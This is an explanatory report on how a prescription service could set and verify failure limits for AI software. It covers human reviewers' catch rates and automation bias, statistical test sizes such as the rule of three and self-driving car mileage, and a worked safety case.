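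The software's severe failure rate is 0.02%, so review would leave the following:

| Catch rate | Severe failure rate | Severe failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.02% | 40 |
| 50% | 0.010% | 20 |
| 60% | 0.008% | 16 |
| 75% | 0.005% | 10 |
| 80% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 2 |

Reviewers must catch 75% of severe failures to equal pharmacists working alone. They would need to catch about 58% to meet HSE's maximum for the public and about 96% to meet MEM. In the earlier example, colleagues caught 15 of the pharmacists' 25 severe errors, or 60%. The same catch rate would leave 16 of the software's severe failures uncaught.

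Each severity class needs its own catch rate, because a wrong dose may be easier to spot than a missing blood test. If reviewers caught 65% of failures in every class, the total harm would fall just below the pharmacists' 15,600 points, but 14 severe failures would remain. A service that allows at most 10 severe failures would still have to reject the arrangement.

The formula also leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly stopped 1% of safe refills, they would add about 2,000 minor failures a year, more than the pharmacists make now. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, includes such mistakes in a joint model:

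error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time (A), the person follows it 80% of the time (R), and the person is right 80% of the time when overruling it (p). The pair would be wrong 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the AI alone. This version assumes that people overrule good and bad advice equally often, so review helps only if p is higher than A. If they overruled mainly bad advice instead, a less accurate reviewer could still help. Tajima estimated R from experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, so the study's accuracy thresholds are illustrations, not standards for nurses.

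### How people respond to bad advice

People often accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. It matters here because reviewers are useful only when the software is wrong, which is when its advice misleads them.

Researchers at Ohio State asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate their concern about ten patients each, using vital signs and lab results. Participants worked without AI help, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. That presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes barely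 helped, even when they contradicted the prediction. The researchers therefore want organisations to test people and AI together, both on cases where the AI does well and on cases where it does badly.

Physicians trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were sound for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

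Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the invented service's reviewers caught 45.5% of severe failures, about 22 a year would still reach patients. But the radiologists had to choose a category on a scale, which is harder than approving or stopping a refill.

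The closest evidence for a pharmacy is more encouraging. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half of them saw only the AI's judgment of whether the pills matched, and the other half also saw how confident the AI was.

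| Situation | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures are shares of correct decisions. The catch rate for dangerous approvals, in the second row, is close to the 75% that the invented service needs. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases with AI advice, so the difference between the two displays is just two decisions out of 30. Across both groups, the pharmacists caught 48 of 60, and 60 cases are too few to rule out a true catch rate below 75%. In addition, almost a quarter of the bottles contained the wrong pills, far more than in a real pharmacy.

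The last row shows that bad advice can also make people reject good work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% unremarkable with the AI and 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

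A service could hide the software's decision until the pharmacist has made one, but the evidence is mixed. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, cite one study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice after making their own decision, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first. Their own experiment with 50 pharmacists measured trust, not catch rates. When the AI in that experiment misidentified a pill, it confused it with one of the same colour and shape 93% of the time. A person would also find many of those mistakes hard to see, so a service that tests its reviewers on obvious errors will overestimate their catch rate.

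### Why rare failures are harder to catch

A pharmacist who reviewed 10,000 of the software's decisions a year would meet about two severe failures. In the tool-search experiment described earlier, volunteers missed far more targets when targets were rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications to find out why. People could tell rare targets from other items about as well as common ones, but they wanted more evidence before reporting them. This increase in caution was larger when targets were rarer, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

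These studies tested visual searches, and few used targets rarer than 1 in 100, so their results don't give a catch rate for failures that occur once in 5,000 requests. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that the published average effect may be too high. Still, a service shouldn't assume that its catch rate will hold when the software improves. If the supplier halved severe failures to 20 a year and the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, eight failures a year would reach patients, the same number as before.

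Reviewers can't reliably report what share of errors they catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but when defects passed the checks, they often missed them and still felt highly confident. One regular AI user the researchers interviewed beforehand described becoming "mindless" once the AI seemed to be doing a good job.

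The service therefore has to measure the catch rate by planting dangerous approvals among the real ones and stopping any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Planting can also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students missed fewer targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets to the 250 real ones. When there were two kinds of target, planting mainly helped students find the kind that the researchers planted more often.

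A pharmacy that planted only drug interactions might get better at catching those but not kidney problems. It should plant several kinds of failure and keep planting them after the initial test. The method seems to work by making failures feel more common, so a pharmacy that stopped would probably catch a smaller share of them than it had measured.

### Reviewing a fifth of the requests

Checking all 200,000 requests uses up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. Suppose the software can instead flag the riskiest fifth, and those 40,000 requests contain 90% of its severe failures. Pharmacists review only those and catch 80% of the failures among them:

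0.02% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.0056%

That is about 11 severe failures a year, slightly more than the pharmacists' 10. Reviewers saw seven of these but didn't catch them. The other four were never flagged, so even perfect reviewers couldn't prevent them. To match the pharmacists, reviewers would have to catch just over 83% of the severe failures in the flagged group.

Reviewing every request is safer if reviewers still catch 80% of severe failures, because only 8 would remain. But they would have less time for each request than if they checked only the flagged fifth, where severe failures are four and a half times as common as in requests overall. If reviewing everything brought the catch rate below 72%, checking only the flagged requests would leave fewer severe failures.

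Better flags and better reviewers can be equally valuable. In the food-aid simulation by Chohlas-Wood, the AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers corrected 80% of those. Raising either rate to 100% would let 21 jurisdictions reach the target error rate by reviewing only the flagged cases. A pharmacy might find it cheaper to give its reviewers more time than to buy a better model.

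### Releasing only what meets a limit

The service could also start with an error limit and work out how much the software may decide alone. Cho and Sun (2026) developed a method for this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. One AI model drafts an answer and another scores it and suggests changes, for up to ten rounds. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold and sends the task to a person if none does.

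Before deployment, experts grade a sample of the answers that would have been released. A statistical test then checks each combination of threshold and number of rounds, with a correction for testing many at once. The organisation uses the passing combination expected to release the most answers. If none passes, people do all the work.

Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, requiring 90% confidence that no more than 5% of released answers were wrong. With 1,000 graded answers, there was usually too little evidence to release anything. With 5,000, the method released 24.17% of answers on average, of which about 1.2% were wrong. Releasing every answer that repeatedly scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 let through 77–87% of all answers, but 5.7–8.2% of those were wrong. On a harder set of questions, the method approved nothing under the 5% limit even with 800 graded answers,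 although the best rule had a measured error rate of 1.48%.

The chosen rule has at least a 90% chance of keeping the long-run error rate among released answers within the limit. This guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the sample and that nobody changes the models or the way they work together, so an update would require a new test. It counts all errors equally and doesn't limit the error rate within any particular group. A prescription service would therefore need separate limits for severe failures and for kidney patients. A limit as low as 0.005% would require tens of thousands of graded answers.

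The guarantee also doesn't cover the work people do. Suppose the software handled the easier half of the prescription requests with a severe failure rate of 0.002%, and pharmacists handled the harder half with a rate of 0.008%. The whole service would have 10 severe failures a year, as it does now.

### Why review can't excuse any error rate

Good review by pharmacists can make unreliable software usable, particularly when its mistakes are obvious. But the software's error rate still matters even if a pharmacist approves every decision, because unless pharmacists catch every failure, the software can fail too often for review to make up for it. If they catch 80% of severe failures, the software can have at most 50 a year before patients are worse off than with the pharmacists alone. If they catch 50%, it can have only 20.

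Making review compulsory doesn't ensure a high catch rate. American lawyers have a professional duty to verify what AI writes for them. Yet *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys and 16 judges. These numbers don't give a catch rate, but hundreds of professionals missed made-up cases, which are among the easiest AI errors to check.

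*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that exists on paper but has little effect. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to disagree, and whether their employer protects them when they do. A pharmacist who has ten seconds per request, or whose manager complains about every delay, may approve almost everything.

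The number of decisions that reviewers overturn is a useful warning sign, but a low number could mean either that the software makes few mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped looking for them. The service can tell which by checking how many of the planted failures the reviewers caught.

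## Testing whether the system meets the limit

Suppose the supplier shows the invented service a trial in which its software decided 10,000 requests without a severe failure. The software's true rate of severe failures could still be much higher than zero. Software that fails severely on 0.02% of requests, four times as often as the pharmacists, would average two severe failures in 10,000 requests but have about a 1 in 7 chance of making none.

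The service should compare its limit with the upper confidence bound, which is the highest true failure rate that is reasonably plausible given the test results. At the usual 95% confidence level, software with a true rate equal to the bound would have a 5% chance of producing results this good. The supplier's software handled 10,000 requests without a severe failure, which puts the bound at 0.03%. The true rate is probably no higher than that, but it could still be up to six times the pharmacists' 0.005%.

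### The rule of three

If the software fails severely on a share p of requests, and each request is independent, its chance of getting through n requests without a severe failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The service wants that chance to be only 5% for software exactly at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. To demonstrate a severe failure rate no higher than 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, the service needs 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 requests with no severe failure. It could collect them in 3.6 months by having the software decide every request alongside the pharmacists, with only the pharmacists' decisions taking effect.

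If the software makes one severe failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the service needs about 95,000 requests. If it makes two, the 3 becomes 6.3. The same formula applies to people: if the pharmacists' 10 severe failures came from one year's records, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 0.0085%, so those records wouldn't show that the pharmacists themselves meet a limit of 0.005%.

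The 3 also depends on the confidence level. The general formula is −ln(α)/p, where α is 1 minus the confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces it to ISO 21448, a standard for car systems that can be dangerous even without a malfunction. The 3 rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 at 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At 50%, the prescription software would need only 14,000 clean requests, so a buyer should ask which level a supplier has used.

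If 20 suppliers submitted software that was exactly at the limit, about one would pass a test at the 95% confidence level by luck. The chance that a particular product that passes is safe also depends on what the service knew about it before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Someone also has to find the failures. If two pharmacists each spent five minutes on every record, grading 60,000 requests would take 10,000 hours. The service could grade only the requests on which the software and the pharmacist disagreed, but it would miss the mistakes that both made. If the graders found only 80% of severe failures, the service would need 75,000 requests with no severe failures found, instead of 60,000.

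### Good software can fail the test

The power of a test is the chance that software that is good enough will pass it. Allowing some failures in a longer test raises the power without making the test easier for software at the limit:

| Severe failures allowed | Requests | Time | Chance of passing at the limit | At half the limit | At a fifth | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 3.6 months | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
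| 1 | 95,000 | 5.7 months | 5% | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | 210,000 | 12.6 months | 5% | 57% | 98% | over 99% |

The hypothetical second product from earlier has 5 severe failures a year against the pharmacists' 10, which is half the limit. It would still fail the shortest test 78% of the time and the year-long test 43% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that software is worse than the pharmacists, and a service that assumes it does may turn down a real improvement.

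Pooling cases is probably the best remedy. Five pharmacies of the same size could collect 60,000 requests in about three weeks and 210,000 in two and a half months. They would have to use the same version of the software and the same definition of a severe failure.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars when Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

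That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths at all. To show that cars are safer than people, a developer needs:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to 80% power. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the test requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. If they are 5% safer, it requires 215 billion miles.

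The human death rate changes, and the distances change with it. Koopman and Widen's more recent figure of about one death per 74 million miles makes each test shorter:

| What the developer wants to show | At the 2013 death rate | At one death per 74 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than people's, with no deaths in the test | 275 million miles | 222 million miles |
| The cars' death rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion miles | 7.1 billion miles |
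| A death rate lower than people's, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion miles | 9.2 billion miles |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed the 222 million in the first row, but one death would raise that requirement to about 351 million. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, where robotaxis have driven little. Waymo has driven about 3% of the 9.2 billion miles in the last row.

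These distances are discouraging mainly when a car is only slightly safer than people. A car five times as safe would have a 98% chance of passing a test that allowed five deaths in about 780 million miles, which is less than three times Waymo's total. Testing injury rates takes fewer miles because injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the 275 million miles needed for deaths falls to 3.9 million for reported injuries.

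Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, criticized the calculation that a 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. He called the figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use. Jones is right that large fleets gather evidence quickly, but by the time 100,000 cars are on the road, the public is already exposed to the failures the test would have found.

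### Limits that testing alone can't reach

The invented service's test is feasible because its limit is fairly loose. The stricter limits considered earlier would take far longer to demonstrate, even with no severe failures and one severe failure in ten being fatal:

| Limit | Clean requests needed | Time at 200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, maximum for the public | 36,000 | 2.2 months |
| Pharmacists' rate | 60,000 | 3.6 months |
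| MEM | 360,000 | 1.8 years |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 3.6 million | 18 years |
| Aviation, counting one request as one flight hour | 3 billion | 15,000 years |

Aviation's limit isn't absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the limit would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years. But testing can't establish that software meets it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

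Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the need for long testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to rule that out is another long run without failures.

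Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. Prescription software is closer to this case than to flight control. At a tenth of a second per request, it could work through a year of old requests in under six hours. However, Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes longer than producing them. Software trained on those old requests might also do better on them than on new ones.

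### Evidence from before the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found substantial shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads, but several can shorten a test if their assumptions hold.

One is to count what the assessor already knows. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times as safe as people. The method then fills in the rest as unfavourably as that belief allows. If the test has no failures, the remaining 10% goes to cars only just worse than the limit, which are the hardest to tell from acceptable ones. For 95% confidence, the result simplifies to:

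n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the developer's target ε, and p is the limit. With 90% prior confidence, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With only 10%, it needs 476 million, because the method also counts the assessor's doubts.

For the prescription software, 90% prior confidence in a failure rate 100 times lower than the limit would cut the test from 60,000 requests to about 15,000. With 10% confidence, the test would grow to about 104,000 requests. At 95% the formula would require no test, so the service has to be strict about where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The fixed allergy rule suggested earlier would qualify, but it would justify confidence only about allergies.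 A supplier's general optimism about its AI model shouldn't count.

### Testing on dangerous cases and near misses

A tester can also split a rare failure into a trigger and a response. Betschinske and colleagues describe this for automatic braking systems, which brake without cause only after falsely predicting a collision. The tester measures how often false predictions occur and, separately, how often they make the car brake.

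Suppose, as before, that 1 request in 100 is dangerous enough to cause severe harm. The software meets the 0.005% limit on dangerous approvals if it approves no more than 0.5% of dangerous requests. By the rule of three, the service could show this by testing 600 known dangerous cases and finding no wrong approvals. It could collect the cases from old records and grade them in days. Because the 1 in 100 is also an estimate, the service should estimate both rates with 97.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence overall. It would then need about 740 cases, or somewhat more if it also used a cautious estimate of how common dangerous requests are.

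This is a huge saving, but the test works only if the known cases resemble the dangerous requests that patients send. Old records contain the interactions that someone noticed, which are presumably easier to detect than the ones nobody noticed. The test also leaves out severe harm from wrongly stopped refills, such as a patient going without insulin.

Counting near misses can also reduce the amount of testing needed, because they are more common than accidents. However, the tester must assume that the relationship between the two is stable. An update that made the software more cautious about borderline doses could halve its near misses without making a rare, confident error any less likely. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars.

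### Simulation and scenarios

Simulated cases are easy to produce, but the simulator may not match reality. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check this with an invented example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but they reach only 83%. Running 4,000 simulations raises this to 91%. They pass 95% only after improving the simulator, which then gives 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%).

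The testers then run 50,000 simulations and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval only 0.3 percentage points wide. That interval covers only the simulator's rate, and the real rate could differ from it by up to the 2 percentage points they agreed to tolerate. A tolerance that large would be useless for a failure limit of 0.005%. A small sample of real driving will usually contain no crashes, so it can't be used to check whether the simulator reproduces them accurately. Zhao and colleagues would also look for evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound.

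Scenario testing puts a system through a chosen set of situations, such as a child running into the road. Some scenarios are much more common than others, so to estimate the overall failure rate, the tester has to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs, as in the failure budget for the emergency brake. Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply by the severity of the likely injuries to estimate risk. Both estimates leave out any scenario that nobody thought to include.

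Scenario tests are often better than random tests at finding faults in rare situations, but Zhao and colleagues show that they aren't always better. If a fault occurs in a common situation, a tester who divides effort equally among dozens of scenarios may test that situation too little to find the fault.

### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose a method called RoMA for checking AI systems against an official limit. It takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many small random changes to it. For each altered version, it records the model's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the tail of the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. An extension called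 gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

gRoMA needs no access to the model's internal workings. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But an error close to 1% would be far larger than a limit of 0.005%, let alone one in a billion. gRoMA calculates its margin of error using a general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 million sampled inputs for a margin of 0.005 percentage points.

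A bell curve that fits the ordinary scores may also be badly wrong about the rarest ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores don't always follow a bell curve, and mention language models given text with typing errors. RoMA measures only whether small changes to the input make a correct answer wrong. If the prescription software consistently ignored a kidney test, its answers might be stable and still wrong. The method is therefore useful for finding fragile models, but it can't replace counting failures on real requests.

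### When a passed test misleads

The rule of three assumes that the test requests resemble those the software will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the invented service were tested at a clinic with no kidney patients, the measured severe failure rate would be about 0.005% instead of 0.02%.

Repeat prescriptions also weaken the evidence. If every patient sends a request each month, the 60,000 requests come from only about 16,700 people. Software that handles someone's request safely in March will probably do so again in April, so the later requests add little evidence. If they added none, the bound would be 3 / 16,700, or 0.018%, which is more than three times the limit. The five pharmacies that pooled their requests for three weeks would largely avoid this problem, because few patients would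 appear twice.

Checking the results repeatedly also weakens a test. Suppose the service plans to test 60,000 requests without a severe failure, sees one, and extends the test to 95,000. Software exactly at the limit now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A second extension, to 126,000 requests with two failures allowed, raises that chance to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. A service that wants to check early can use a sequential test, which sets in advance when the checks happen and a stricter standard for each one.

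Suppliers can get the same advantage by resubmitting. If a supplier makes ten superficial changes to software that is exactly at the limit, and tests each version separately, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass. The service should ask for the results of every attempt, including the failed ones.

Even a large test may include too few cases from one group to judge how well the system performs for it. Only about 1,200 of the 60,000 requests would come from kidney patients. Even if none of those led to a severe failure, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be 0.25%, 50 times the overall limit. The test would almost certainly detect the original software's problem, since that software would average nine severe failures in this group. But it could easily miss a rate ten times the pharmacists'. Demonstrating a rate of 0.005% for kidney patients alone would take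 15 years at their usual 4,000 requests a year. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the AI Act's documentation rules require providers to state accuracy levels for relevant groups. A buyer should also ask for each group's number of cases and the upper bound on its failure rate.

Poor records can make a long test less useful than it looks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The paper finds that logs that record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The invented service should record each error's severity class and whether it was a wrong approval or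 a wrong stop.

Even a well-run test applies only to the conditions in which it took place. A new drug or a different layout for blood test results could change the failure rate. Strigini concedes that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. A supplier that doesn't have enough evidence under that assumption will not have enough when conditions change.

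Software updates are the hardest change to handle. In one example from Zhao and colleagues' 2020 study, a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, that version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs 170 million, more than the original did. This is because the strong prior evidence was about the old version, and the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

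A supplier that updates its prescription software every month cannot complete a 3.6-month test of any version. The service should therefore require the supplier to freeze the version for the whole test and release that same version afterwards.

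## Arguing for release in a safety case

Even if the supplier freezes its software and passes the service's test, the result depends on assumptions about the limit, the graders and future patients. In a safety case, the service gives its reasons for accepting those assumptions so that someone else can check them.

The writer starts with a top claim, such as "this software is safe enough to release here", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For example, the claim that reviewers catch most dangerous approvals could rest on a test with planted failures. The writer also states the assumptions behind each claim, such as reviewers having as much time per request after release as they had in the test. Finally, the writer lists what engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would defeat a claim if they proved correct. One such doubt is that the reviewers may have been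 unusually careful because they knew when the test was taking place. The service can answer it by planting failures on unannounced days.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) says a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain a product argument, that the vehicle meets its risk limits, and a process argument, that the company is capable of building such a vehicle. It adds a "soundness argument", which explains why anyone should trust the rest. Evidence about process is a poor substitute for counting failures, because a supplier with excellent procedures can still sell dangerous software. But when failures are too rare to count, it may be much of the evidence available.

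Loba and colleagues also prefer "absence of unreasonable risk" to "safe" as the top claim, because people may take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong. But the car industry defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under society's moral concepts, and this definition gives no threshold.

### Where the practice came from

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that several industries adopted this kind of argument after disasters. One of their examples is Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and Britain made this a legal duty. According to Cieslik and colleagues, safety cases are also central to British railway regulations and a British defence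 standard.

A regulator that relies on a checklist has to know in advance what can go wrong. With a safety case, the operator has to work that out and explain it. This suits new technology, whose makers usually understand it better than the regulator does, but it also lets the makers choose which evidence to present.

### Overall limits and limits for each scenario

Favarò and colleagues distinguish an acceptance criterion from a validation target, which is the value a test must reach to show the system meets the criterion. The service's criterion might be a severe failure rate of at most 0.005%, and its target might be 60,000 test requests without a severe failure. A supplier that treated the target as the criterion could satisfy it with 60,000 easy requests.

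Loba and colleagues divide the criteria into two kinds. "Global" criteria limit the system's overall failure rate, measured statistically where it will operate. "Scenario-based" criteria limit the risk in a particular situation, such as a child running out between parked cars or a patient on blood thinners starting an antibiotic that interacts with them.

The service needs both an overall ceiling on severe failures and limits for specific scenarios. Suppose the antibiotic combination comes up in four requests a year. Software that wrongly approved all four could still meet an overall ceiling of 10 severe failures. Scenario limits alone would miss any situation that nobody had listed.

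Setting a number for each scenario is difficult. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that regulators describe good driving in words, and that turning those words into numerical criteria for Europe's many scenarios and driving cultures would take far more work than anyone has done. Loba and colleagues leave the question of how the overall limit relates to the limits for each scenario to future research.

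Following the car standard ISO 21448, Loba and colleagues also separate known scenarios from unknown ones. The developer reduces the risk from known hazards until it is tolerable, and has to justify confidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones won't exceed any limit. One sign Waymo uses is how often its staff still discover new situations that could cause serious injuries (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*).

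The service could turn that idea into an estimate with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

u ≈ k / n

Here n is the number of cases in a random sample, k is the number of kinds of case that appeared exactly once, and u is the share of future cases of a kind not yet seen. Suppose the service sorts 600 dangerous requests by kind and finds 12 kinds that appear only once. About 2% of future dangerous requests will be of a new kind. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, as before, that is 40 requests a year.

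In the worst case, the software would approve all 40. To stay within 10 severe failures a year even then, the service would need no more than three kinds that appeared only once. This is pessimistic, because the software would probably handle many new kinds correctly. The result also depends on how finely the service sorts its cases. But a result like 12 is a good reason to collect more cases before claiming that the list of hazards is nearly complete.

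### A safety case for the prescription software

In this invented safety case, pharmacists decide all requests from patients with recorded kidney disease, and the software decides the rest. It flags the riskiest fifth of its decisions, which a pharmacist reviews before they take effect. The service tests the whole arrangement on 210,000 new requests, while its usual pharmacists make the decisions that patients receive. The trial finds four severe failures, which gives an upper confidence bound of 8.7 a year.

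| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The arrangement is safe enough for repeat prescriptions at this service | The four claims below | Any serious doubt that remains unanswered |
| Severity ceilings | At most 1,800 minor, 190 moderate and 10 severe failures a year | About 1,400 minor, 160 moderate and 4 severe, with a bound of 8.7 for severe | Graders may have missed some failures |
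| Comparison with pharmacists | Less weighted harm than the pharmacists' 15,600 points | About 8,400 points, or 13,300 if severe failures are at their bound | The pharmacists may have lacked the software's interaction alerts |
| Review | Pharmacists catch 80% of the severe failures in flagged requests | Planted failures of several kinds | The flags may work mainly for kidney patients |
| Limits of use | The software decides no requests from kidney patients, and only the tested version runs | Tests of the rule that sends requests to pharmacists | **Some patients have kidney disease that their records don't show** |

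The service can check whether graders miss failures by planting known ones among the records they read. If the graders find less than 87% of the severe planted failures, the corrected bound rises above 10 and the software no longer meets the ceiling. The service can address the doubt about alerts by giving the pharmacists the same alerts during the comparison.

The doubt about the flags comes from two earlier results. The flagged fifth contained 36 of the software's 40 severe failures (90%), but 30 of the 40 affected kidney patients. If the flags caught all 30, they caught only 6 of the other 10. Once kidney patients go to pharmacists, the flags would catch 60% of the remaining severe failures instead of 90%. The trial answers this doubt because it counted the failures left after review, including any the flags missed.

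The doubt in bold should block release. The trial can't resolve it, because the graders read the same incomplete records as the software. The bound of 8.7 severe failures a year leaves room for only 1.3 more. If the software fails these patients as often as it fails other kidney patients (0.75% of requests), about 170 requests a year would use up that room, and 14 patients ordering every month would send that many. Each of them would also face 150 times the severe failure rate of patients without kidney disease, so the service couldn't excuse the problem by showing that there are few such patients.

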